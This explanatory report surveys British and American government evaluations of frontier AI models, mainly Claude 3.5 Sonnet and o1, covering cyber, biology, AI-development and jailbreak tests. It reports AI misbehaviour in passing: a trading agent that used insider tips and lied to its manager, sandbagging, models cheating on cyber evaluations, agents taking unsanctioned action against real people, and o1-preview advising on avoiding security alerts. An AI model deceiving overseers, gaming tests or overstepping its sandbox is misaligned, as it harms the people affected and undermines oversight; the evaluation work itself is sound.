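# Risk domains in published government evaluations of frontier AI models

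## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what their reports contain

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability when released. Developers test their own frontier models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, along with those of outside testers, in a document called a system card. Since late 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States have also published their own reports on named models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Each report covers one or more risk domains, which are areas of possible harm such as biology or cyber (attacks on computer systems), and some cover four.

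### The two institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute grew out of a taskforce set up barely five months earlier. Around the time of the launch, according to the UK government, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI described itself as a secondary check and not a regulator. It lacked the capacity to test every model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models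 by November 2024. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, which kept the same initials. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications.

The American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), created after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. On 3 June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, according to the U.S. Department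 of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it "recently renamed" on 28 October. Its model reports from 2025 and 2026 use the older initials, CAISI. It is unclear how much the centre still publishes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, described a tiny division that had no permanent leader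 and had stopped publishing its research. But on 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on draft guidance on methods. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the agency's term for AI.)

Access is voluntary in both countries, so neither institute can test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Once an open-weight model is released, however, anyone, including an institute, can download its parameters and run it without permission.

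### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures the best a model can do on a task. In one early example, UK AISI tested language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such a score measures knowledge and doesn't show whether the model would share it with someone who meant harm.

A safeguard evaluation tests whether a model's built-in defences stop harmful requests, including under attack. The usual attack is a jailbreak, an input written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In early work with the company Faculty AI, UK AISI found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting and get help with a dual-use task (one with both harmless and harmful applications). More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and the institute judged that people with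 fairly little skill could carry them out.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts against its instructions or its user's interests without anyone asking it to. For the 2023 summit, the research group Apollo Research set up a language model as a trading agent for a fictional company. The researchers told the model that insider trading is illegal. They then sent it messages suggesting that the company might go bankrupt, and a "colleague" passed on a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and it frequently gave a false answer when its manager asked whether it had inside information. UK AISI added that this single example does not show how likely such behaviour is in real use.

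Safeguards can distort a capability evaluation. If a model refuses to answer a question about a toxin, it gets the same mark as a model that does not know the answer, and the test understates what the model could do for an attacker with a good jailbreak. Developers therefore often supply CAISI with versions that have reduced safeguards or none, as NIST explained in May 2026. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, UK AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting it.

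### How the institutes run a test

The first joint report, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November 2024), listed four techniques that are also a good guide to the later reports.

Question answering is the cheapest kind of test. The model answers a set of questions on a topic, another model usually grades the answers, and a person who knows the correct answers checks the grading. UK AISI has described such automated tests as broad but shallow, and useful mainly for deciding what to investigate further.

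Agent tasks come closer to real work. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, rather than giving a single reply as a chatbot would. Testers place the model in a virtual environment, give it a task and some tools, and let it run until it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of steps. The standard agent task in cybersecurity is capture-the-flag, in which testers hide a string of characters in a target system and the agent has to find a weakness, get in and read the string. Scoring is easy because the string the agent returns is either right or wrong.

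The score is harder to interpret. Testers choose the limit on steps or computing power, and UK AISI found in 2026 that raising such limits changes the capability it measures, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. In July 2026 it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a correct string does not always mean that the agent solved the task as intended. The test environment also has to be properly closed. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed the security arrangements for its tests.

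In expert probing ("qualitative probing" in the joint report), a scientist reviews the model as it works to understand its abilities and limits in more detail than an answer key allows. In the joint report, red teaming means having machine-learning experts try to write jailbreaks or other hostile inputs. UK AISI uses the term more broadly, to include specialists spending time with a model to find out what it can do, so "red teaming" can refer to a capability evaluation in one document and a safeguard evaluation in another.

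Both institutes are also interested in uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people beyond what they could already do. Ilott and Leung compared them to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates using AI while researchers measure whether it helps them with a potentially harmful task. Of all these methods, uplift studies come closest to measuring what a government wants to know about misuse, but they need human participants, unlike question sets and agent tasks.

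### Reading the scores

A success rate of 40% on a set of tasks means little by itself. The institutes therefore run the same tests on already available models, called reference models, and sometimes on human experts. These comparisons are imprecise when there are few tasks. In a set of 40 tasks, one more success raises the score by 2.5 percentage points. If the tasks are a random sample and the true success rate *p* is about one third, the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40), is more than 7 points. US AISI and UK AISI warned in their first joint report that smaller differences between models might fall within the margin of error.

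A second complication is the number of attempts. Some reports give results as Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of ten attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and so solves the task at least once with a probability of about 65%. For a chance *p* per attempt, the probability of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

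The formula works for a single task but not for an average over many. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of two tasks, a 10% chance on each of four others, and no chance on another four. With one attempt at each, it will solve 22% of the ten tasks on average. With ten attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first two and, on average, about 65% of the next four, for a Pass@10 of 46%. Putting the 22% average into the formula would give 92%, twice the true figure, because more attempts don't help with the four tasks the model can't solve.

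Pass@10 is the more relevant measure when an attacker can retry freely and tell when an attempt has worked, while the single-attempt rate matters more if a failed attempt sets off an alarm. A Pass@10 figure from one report is not comparable with a single-attempt figure from another.

### Which reports count

UK AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, shortly before the AI summit in Seoul. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the tests took place in April and covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, which is close to the later choice of domains. AISI (2024) identified the five models, all in public use, only by colour (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow), so readers could compare the models but could not tell who had developed them.

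A comparison of risk domains requires reports that a government body has published about a named model, so the May 2024 update is a forerunner. This rule excludes system cards, even those containing government results, because the developer decides what goes into them. It also excludes UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which pools two years of testing to show trends, and DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American centre. FedScoop reported that the government chose the subject of DualChem, but Scale tested roughly 30 models and released the results.

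In rough date order, going by the news pages of UK AISI and NIST, the main cases are these:

- 2024: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 19 November); Llama 3.1 405B (the American, British and Singaporean institutes, October and November); o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 18 December).
- 2025: DeepSeek's models (CAISI); Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (UK AISI, 26 November); Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI).
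- 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 (UK AISI, spring); DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, tests in April); GLM-5.2 (CAISI, after the model's release on 16 June); Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, July); GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI, 28 September).

The Llama exercise is unusual on this list because U.S. AISI, UK AISI and SG AISI ran it to learn how to test a model together. They stated that new results were not the aim.

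Only the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are full pre-deployment evaluations, in which the institutes tested a model across several domains before its public release. The British tests of November 2025 included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 but covered only alignment. Llama 3.1, the DeepSeek models, both Kimi models and GLM-5.2 were already public when they were tested. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after the model's release, but the institutes had tested the model and given Anthropic the findings beforehand. The dates of UK AISI's posts on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra likewise do not establish when the testing took place.

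The institutes do not present their evaluations as clearance for release. UK AISI stated in 2024 that its evaluations are not comprehensive, that they do not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it is not responsible for companies' release decisions. Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates". US AISI and UK AISI called the findings in their first joint report preliminary, citing limited time and resources.

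These disclaimers reflect the limits of the tests as well as legal caution. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt, better tools or a higher step limit might have brought success. Safeguard results may likewise understate a developer's defences, because they apply only to the version that the testers attacked, and the developer may have further, untested defences around the model.

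## Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024: four domains tested jointly

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October Sonnet) on 22 October 2024, under the same name as a model it had released in June (the June Sonnet). UK AISI had also tested the June Sonnet before its release, according to a passage from Anthropic's model card quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The October Sonnet was the first model for which the British and American institutes published joint results.

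The testing was only partly joint. The institutes divided the work and each ran its own tests, but they helped each other with methods and with interpreting the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the testing as parallel.

| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five question sets from LAB-Bench | Findings not published |
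| Cyber | Cybench (40 public tasks) | 47 tasks, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from MLAgentBench | 14 families of tasks |
| Safeguards | HarmBench requests | HarmBench, AgentHarm and a private set on criminal activity |

US AISI and UK AISI described their procedure in a technical report of almost 50 pages. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a separate set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the prompts or test environment that might have held the model back. They fixed these before running the full tests. The agents ran in a simple loop. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed one action, a program carried it out, and the output went into a record that the model saw in the next round.

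The reference models were the June Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, although not every test included all three. The institutes had tuned their agents for the two Sonnets, so some of the October Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI models may come from the tuning. They accepted this because they mainly wanted to avoid missing a jump in dangerous ability. On the other hand, they spent far less on each task than it would cost to hire a person, and more attempts or a better agent might have raised the scores.

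### Biology

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about the practical work of biology research. US AISI preferred it to tests of textbook knowledge because models already scored at or near expert level on many of those, so a further gain would say little about risk. LAB-Bench also came with scores from PhD-level biologists. US AISI used five of its eight question sets, with 1,166 questions in all:

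- SeqQA (600 questions): reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.
- TableQA (244): interpreting tables in research papers.
- FigQA (181): interpreting figures in research papers.
- ProtocolQA (108): finding and fixing problems in laboratory protocols.
- CloningScenarios (33): planning multi-step molecular cloning, in which a researcher assembles and copies pieces of DNA.

The other three sets cover finding information in the literature, databases and papers' supplementary files. US AISI ran them only in a side experiment that repeated the benchmark's original procedure. It considered SeqQA, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios the most relevant to biological risk, since anyone working with a pathogen would need the laboratory skills they test.

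For SeqQA and CloningScenarios, US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter loaded with standard bioinformatics packages, because the human experts had been free to use software on these questions. The humans had also been able to decline a question, while the models had to choose an answer, so US AISI gave the humans credit for each declined question equal to the probability of guessing it correctly.

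With these adjustments, the October Sonnet scored slightly above the human experts on SeqQA, about level with them on TableQA, and significantly below them on the other three sets. Without the software, it scored significantly below the experts on SeqQA as well. The software had no clear effect on CloningScenarios, but that set has only 33 questions, so the standard error on a score near 50% is almost 9 percentage points, and the evaluation could easily have missed a moderate effect.

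A poor score on a multiple-choice test like SeqQA is fairly good evidence that a model lacks practical knowledge. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others, and because answering a question about a protocol is different from carrying it out. US AISI recommended open-ended questions and uplift studies in which people do real laboratory work with AI help. It also said that the test covered practical research tasks and left out "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". The link to misuse is therefore indirect, since the skills SeqQA tests are needed both to design a vaccine and to modify a dangerous virus.

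*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LAB-Bench from the same team, acknowledges that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier, pasted DNA sequences straight into the question, and showed figures without the papers around them. The new benchmark mostly asks for open responses and often makes the model find or open the source itself. Accuracy on it was 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model. The paper also notes that scores on the original CloningScenarios had risen past the human level, so that part of the 2024 finding did not hold for long.

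The joint report gives only the American results on biology. UK AISI was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and the two institutes did not explain why (a later section discusses possible reasons). The omission matters because other British tests gave a rather different picture of biology. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI wrote that models had first beaten biology PhDs on its private, open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024, months before US AISI found the October Sonnet below expert level on most of LAB-Bench. Both findings can be true because the questions were different, but someone who read only the joint report would have seen just the more reassuring one.

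### Cyber

Both institutes published cyber results, and UK AISI's are the most detailed part of the report. UK AISI drew up a provisional list of nine skills that matter for judging the risk of attacks and tested six of them. The table gives the October Sonnet's Pass@10 scores where the institutes published a figure.

| Skill | Non-expert tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering vulnerabilities | Similar to June Sonnet | 36% (apprentice) |
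| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 82% | Same as June Sonnet (apprentice) |
| Social engineering (gaining access by deceiving people) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Using and developing malicious code | Not tested | Not tested |
| Network operations | 72% | None of 4 solved |
| Mastery of operating systems | 64% | 50% (apprentice) |
| Knowledge of critical national infrastructure and its suppliers | Not tested | Not tested |
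| Planning an attack | 69% | None solved |
| Executing a long attack | 75% | None solved |

Each difficulty level describes the person needed to solve the task. Level 1 is a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with little security knowledge. Level 2 is an apprentice with one to three years of professional security experience, level 3 is a practitioner with three to ten years, and level 4 is a veteran expert. Levels 5 and 6 are moderately resourced and well-resourced nation states. Reviewers rated each task separately for every skill it involved. For example, they rated breaking out of a restricted part of a Linux system as apprentice level for exploitation but non-expert level for networking. The ratings are expert judgements, informed by human competitors' results for the 15 tasks that came from a public competition. Most of the 47 tasks were at levels 1 and 2, a few were at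 levels 3 and 4, and none were higher.

Across all skills, UK AISI reported that the October Sonnet had a Pass@10 of 90% on the 29 non-expert tasks, against 82% for the June Sonnet and 52% for GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks, the October Sonnet scored 36%, the June Sonnet 29% and GPT-4o zero, which means the October Sonnet solved five tasks, only one more than the June Sonnet. Its clearest gain over the June Sonnet was in exploiting vulnerabilities at the non-expert level, where the score rose from 59% to 82% on 17 tasks. All the models failed three tasks rated practitioner level or above.

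UK AISI staff also worked through three hard tasks with the model, giving it hints or editing its steps to find out how much help it needed, because a failure alone doesn't show how close it came. In one task, it had to log in as an administrator by tampering with a website's cookies, and it failed to write a working exploit even after the tester supplied the correct strategy and part of the code. In another, it found every device on a network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. In the third, it repeatedly found two of the three weaknesses but made no progress on the cryptographic one, which was central to the task. These results cover only three tasks, but they are more informative about misuse than the percentages, because a real attacker could also step in when the model gets stuck.

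UK AISI did not test three skills that it had listed as relevant to risk. It noted that uplift studies, expert probing or other methods might better suit some of them, such as malicious code and social engineering. That makes sense for social engineering, because success depends on how a person reacts and there is no flag to find. At least part of the gap therefore comes from the method available, and the six tested skills are not necessarily the six that UK AISI thought most dangerous.

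The private tasks were partly meant to deal with contamination, in which a model has seen a task or its solution during training. UK AISI found slightly lower scores on the private tasks than on the public ones. This could be a sign of contamination, but the tasks were too few and the two groups too different to be sure.

US AISI used only public tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions, in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. It measures difficulty by first solve time, the time that passed in the competition before any human team solved the task. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure is more objective than a reviewer's rating, although US AISI pointed out that team sizes and rules differed between competitions.

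The October Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 tasks (32.5%) in at least one of ten attempts, and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). The October Sonnet succeeded in an average of 26.5% of single attempts, with a standard error of 6.6 points, and the June Sonnet and o1-preview were both within about a point of that. US AISI concluded that any difference from the best reference models was smaller than the measurement error.

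Eleven of the 40 tasks had a first solve time of 11 minutes or less, and the October Sonnet solved nine of those. It solved only four of the other 29, and the hardest of those four had taken the first human team 75 minutes. No model solved a task with a longer first solve time. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, none of the eight models, which included GPT-4o and the June Sonnet, solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes without step-by-step guidance. US AISI gave each model ten attempts, used a different agent and fixed faults in some of the tasks, and all four models it tested solved the 75-minute task at least once. A capability score depends on the test set-up as well as the model, and here the set-up mattered more than the choice between the June and October versions of Sonnet.

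Zhang and colleagues argued that carefully chosen capture-the-flag tasks are effective proxies for real hacking, but acknowledged that a typical task tests one skill in isolation, while a real operation may chain several vulnerabilities together. US AISI's list of desirable future tests includes tasks closer to real operations, such as finding vulnerabilities in larger and more realistic codebases and networks, gathering intelligence on a target organisation, writing malware, and moving through a company network while evading its defences. Capturing a flag in a small test system is evidence that a model has one skill an attacker would need, but much weaker evidence that it could complete an attack on an organisation that is defending itself.

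Both sets of results were soon out of date. By late 2025, according to AISI, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, and one had completed expert-level tasks. (These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2024, since AISI now reported average success and in one place described an apprentice as having less than a year's experience.) Cybench no longer distinguishes between the best models. In 2026 both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in a 35-task subset at the first attempt, according to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. In July 2026 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described several new benchmarks, which were built around realistic attacks because older, fixed tests were no longer informative.

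### Software and AI development

The third domain is less obviously about harm, but the institutes gave two reasons for including it. First, AI systems that speed up AI research make it harder for AI safety research to keep pace, so it is useful to know how much AI research they can do. Second, a general-purpose model that can't itself do something dangerous, such as run a cyber attack, might help someone build a specialised model that can.

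US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model or make it run faster. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024), in *MLAgentBench*, had introduced it with 13 tasks, and the best agent they tried, built on Claude 3 Opus, succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. US AISI kept nine. They included predicting house prices, recognising sea creatures in underwater photographs and speeding up a language model. Each task has its own measure of quality, so US AISI converted the results to a common scale:

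score = (*x* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*)

Here *x* is the agent's result, *b* is the baseline (usually the result of the code it started with) and *h* is the best result on a public leaderboard or, where there was none, the highest possible result. For example, if the starting code classifies 50% of images correctly, the best human entry 90% and the agent's version 80%, the agent scores 75%. Results worse than the baseline score zero.

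The October Sonnet averaged 57% across nine tasks. The best reference model, the June Sonnet, averaged 48% according to US AISI and UK AISI's summary of the findings and 46% according to their detailed results. With nine tasks, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and it varied widely from task to task. The October Sonnet did best on six tasks, but it scored 10% on speeding up a language model, compared with the June Sonnet's 47%.

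These scores probably overstate the agents' ability to do independent research. Huang and colleagues found that success ranged from 100% on older, well-established datasets to zero on some recent competitions, which may have appeared after the model's training. US AISI's nine tasks include one of those older datasets, CIFAR-10. US AISI also dropped four tasks that had little or no starting code, because the agent would have spent much of its time setting up a first working version. That was sensible for a short exercise, but such setup is a large part of working independently.

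UK AISI's 14 families of tasks were more varied, and it had adapted just over half of them from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents do long tasks. It sorted them by the time a human expert would need, from a few minutes to several hours, and by type:

- Software engineering, such as repairing a faulty Linux server. The October Sonnet succeeded 66% of the time, the June Sonnet 64% and GPT-4o 48%.
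- General reasoning, such as finding information in a collection of web pages. The scores were 47% for the October Sonnet, 29% for the June Sonnet and 35% for GPT-4o.
- Machine learning, such as finding the bugs in a training run that is going badly. The October Sonnet scored 5% and the other two zero.

Each percentage is a plain average over families, so a family with 20 runs counts as much as one with 1,000. These averages can hide large differences between tasks. The near-tie in software engineering combines a gain in debugging small software libraries (from 60% to 95%) with a drop in building a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface to steal users' access keys (from 50% to 20%). The second task is the only one in the suite that is plainly a misuse scenario. UK AISI disclosed that it had not run some tasks as often as intended and could not always tell a technical fault from a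 failure by the agent.

One of the longer tasks, which would take an expert about six hours, required models to write a fast program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. No model succeeded. UK AISI staff read the October Sonnet's attempts and found that it tried a wider range of solutions than the other models. But it never tested its program on a small sample or measured which parts were slow, which a human programmer probably would have done.

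Of the four domains, this one comes closest to autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks, including AI development, without human help. None of the four is called autonomy, but UK AISI used similar names elsewhere. Its April 2024 tests had a domain called "Autonomous Systems", and when AISI published the results in May, it explained that the concern was agents taking sequences of actions in ways that "might be difficult for humans to control". Its website listed "autonomous capabilities" among the risks it evaluated.

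The tasks in the joint report are relevant to loss of control because an agent that can work for hours without supervision, or do AI research, has abilities it would need to escape human control. The joint exercise did not test behaviour closer to loss of control, such as whether a model could copy itself to another computer or pay for its own computing power. UK AISI published results on simplified tasks of that kind in 2025. When the institutes explained the purpose of the joint tests, they wrote about the speed of AI progress and people using AI to build harmful tools, not about a model acting against its users. A low score on these tasks is some reassurance about autonomy in late 2024, because a model that can't finish a six-hour programming job is unlikely to manage a harder project unaided. The tasks did not measure whether the model was inclined to use its abilities, so even a high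 score would have shown only that it had them.

### Safeguards

For the fourth domain, the institutes sent the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet requests it normally refuses, first unaltered and then with jailbreaks, and measured how much it helped.

HarmBench, the one dataset both institutes used, is a public collection of 510 harmful requests in seven categories. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (*HarmBench*, 2024) wrote the requests after summarising the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, so the collection largely reflects what developers had decided to forbid. The institutes used three of the categories, which cover chemical and biological weapons and drugs, cybercrime, and other illegal activities. They left out copyright, misinformation, harassment and "general harm".

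UK AISI also used a private set of 115 requests called Criminal Activity, in which the user asks for direct help with a crime rather than just for information a criminal might find useful. UK AISI wrote the set in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which suggested rewording some requests and proposed new ones. Published evaluations rarely show another government department shaping the content of a test. For the October Sonnet, UK AISI used the parts on suicide, self-harm and harm to others; fraud and identity theft; and illegal buying and selling.

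The third dataset, *AgentHarm*, tests agents. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), some at UK AISI and others at the security company Gray Swan AI, wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories and expanded them to 440 by varying the amount of detail and adding hints. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a passport by email. The search engine and email program are imitations that return prepared text, so nothing is sent outside the test. The score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low. UK AISI chose tasks on self-harm, terrorism, violence, fraud and cybercrime.

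UK AISI developed its main attack against the June Sonnet, where it worked almost every time, and reused it unchanged on the October Sonnet. With one attempt per request, the October Sonnet complied with 77.8% of HarmBench requests and 71.8% of Criminal Activity requests. With five attempts, it complied at least once with 97.8% and 85.3%, respectively. On AgentHarm, a different attack raised the compliance rate from 12.9% to 84.4% and the score for completing the harmful task from 5.8% to 70.6%.

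Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which makes them less worrying. UK AISI checked for this with GPQA, a set of difficult but harmless science questions. The October Sonnet answered 60.6% correctly without the main attack and 60.1% with it, so an attacker would have lost almost no capability.

US AISI tested four attacks and rated how helpful the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. UK AISI had developed one of the attacks and modified another. Without an attack, 98% of replies got a 1. Under each attack, at least half got a 4 or a 5. The grader was a language model, an unreleased version of the October Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing. US AISI compared its marks with those of its own staff on 50 replies. The model and the staff gave the same mark on 32 and were within one point of each other on 47. This is reasonable agreement, but the staff had marked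 by intuition, without written criteria.

Both institutes concluded that the safeguards they tested were easy to get around, and noted that earlier research had found the same for other public models. The drop from the June Sonnet's near-total compliance is weak evidence that Anthropic had improved its defences, because an attack developed for one model often works less well on the next for incidental reasons. UK AISI also tried two other public attacks, and the October Sonnet was more vulnerable than the June Sonnet to one and less to the other.

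A high compliance rate means that refusals won't stop a determined user, but it is weaker evidence of how much damage that user could then do. UK AISI's grader checked whether a reply addressed the request, not whether the information was correct. AISI cautioned in 2025 that compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice. The requests also vary in danger. Mazeika and colleagues wanted HarmBench to include many requests where a chatbot would help more than a search engine. They achieved this mainly with requests that come with a document or an image, but US AISI used the "standard" requests, which have neither. Andriushchenko and colleagues described the AgentHarm tasks as proxies for harm that are relatively easy by design and don't prove that a model can do something dangerous from start to finish.

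The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was more alarmed. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* put the biology and safeguard results together and called dangerous capabilities with weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It argued that in other industries a product that failed such tests would face a recall. The Center was right to consider the two findings together, since a safeguard matters only if the model could do something dangerous without it. But its evidence of dangerous capability was the score on SeqQA, where the model needed bioinformatics software to narrowly beat the experts, and it did not mention the three question sets on which the model did clearly worse than they did. Testing whether a jailbroken October Sonnet could give a novice biological help that works in a laboratory would settle the matter, but neither institute published such a test.

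## OpenAI's o1, December 2024: three domains, and help from security agencies

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. An early version, o1-preview, had been one of the reference models in the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 before its release, gave OpenAI their findings, and published them on 18 December, four weeks after their first joint report. OpenAI (2024) mentioned these tests in the o1 system card but left out the results, which are public only in the institutes' technical report and NIST's shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

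### What changed in a month

The first joint report begins with biology and ends with safeguards. The second covers cyber, biology, and software and AI development, in that order, and has no safeguards section. It also omits red teaming from its list of methods. The institutes' November disclaimer described tests of "model capabilities and safeguards", but the December version mentioned only capabilities.

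US AISI and UK AISI did not explain why they left out the safeguards domain. They disclosed, under limitations, that the version they tested did not have all the mitigations (protective measures) planned for the public release, but they did not list the missing mitigations or connect them with the missing domain. They made no claims about any other version of o1.

Public evidence on o1's safeguards therefore came mainly from its developer. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak tests and also had the model attacked in a contest hosted by Gray Swan, the security company that had worked with UK AISI on AgentHarm. In the contest, about 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI explained that o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once a jailbreak had worked, so more of them counted as violations. The 6% isn't comparable with the October Sonnet's 78%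 compliance under UK AISI's main attack, because the contest counted every attempt by its participants, good or bad, while UK AISI used an attack it already knew worked on an earlier model.

UK AISI did test OpenAI's safeguards later, working with the company between May and August 2025 on the defences of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent against biological misuse, according to CyberScoop. The lack of safeguard tests in the o1 report is therefore weak evidence of any change in the institute's mission.

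### The results

NIST judged o1 largely on a par with the reference models, but more capable in cryptography. The main scores were as follows.

| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US, Pass@10) | 45% | 35% |
| Non-expert cyber tasks (UK, Pass@10) | 79% | 90% |
| Apprentice cyber tasks (UK, Pass@10) | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US, average score) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK, single attempt) | 50% | 67% |
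| Machine learning (UK, single attempt) | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK, single attempt) | 57% | 58% |

The scores in this table aren't comparable with those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first report, even where the test has the same name. The October Sonnet was a reference model this time, and its scores had changed. On MLAgentBench, its score fell from 57% to 49%, and the June Sonnet's fell from 46% to 30%. On the British apprentice-level cyber tasks, the October Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46%. The institutes had changed parts of the set-up between reports. For example, US AISI now gave agents up to 100 messages per attempt on MLAgentBench instead of 60.

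### Cyber

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks and the best reference models solved 14. The standard error on each score is about 8 percentage points, but o1's lead is more consistent than that suggests because it solved every task that any reference model solved. The lead still rests on very few tasks.

Three of the 18 tasks, all in cryptography, were not solved by any reference model. The first human teams to solve them took 36, 42 and 65 minutes. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved the 42-minute task in all ten attempts, the 65-minute task in three and the 36-minute task in one. It solved no task with a first solve time above 75 minutes, which had also been the limit in November. But it solved the 75-minute task in every attempt, while the October Sonnet had solved it in only two of ten in the first report. o1 also kept solving more tasks late in its runs, after the other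 models had mostly levelled off, so it might have solved more with a limit above 100 messages.

o1 compared less favourably with other models on UK AISI's tasks. The October Sonnet beat o1 on the non-expert tasks and solved a practitioner-level exploitation task that o1 did not. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved no task that every other model had failed.

o1's apprentice-level score is uncertain because the institutes published two figures. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI put it at 46% in the overview of the cyber tests, level with the best reference model, the October Sonnet. The report's detailed results and the summary, which NIST updated in February 2025, both give 36%, so that is probably the intended figure. But it does not fit the 13 tasks that UK AISI said it had used. Five successes out of 13 would make 38%, and six would make 46%. (Five out of 14,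 the number of apprentice tasks in November, would make 36%.) Whichever figure is right, o1 and the October Sonnet were at most about one task apart, which is too little to rank them.

UK AISI also did less hands-on work than in November, when its staff coached the October Sonnet through three hard tasks. It said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber ability because of time constraints and other limits of the exercise. It based one finding on earlier tests of o1-preview, which had warned users when a recommended technique might set off security alerts and advised them on how to avoid this. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same, because it was better than o1-preview at the automated networking tasks.

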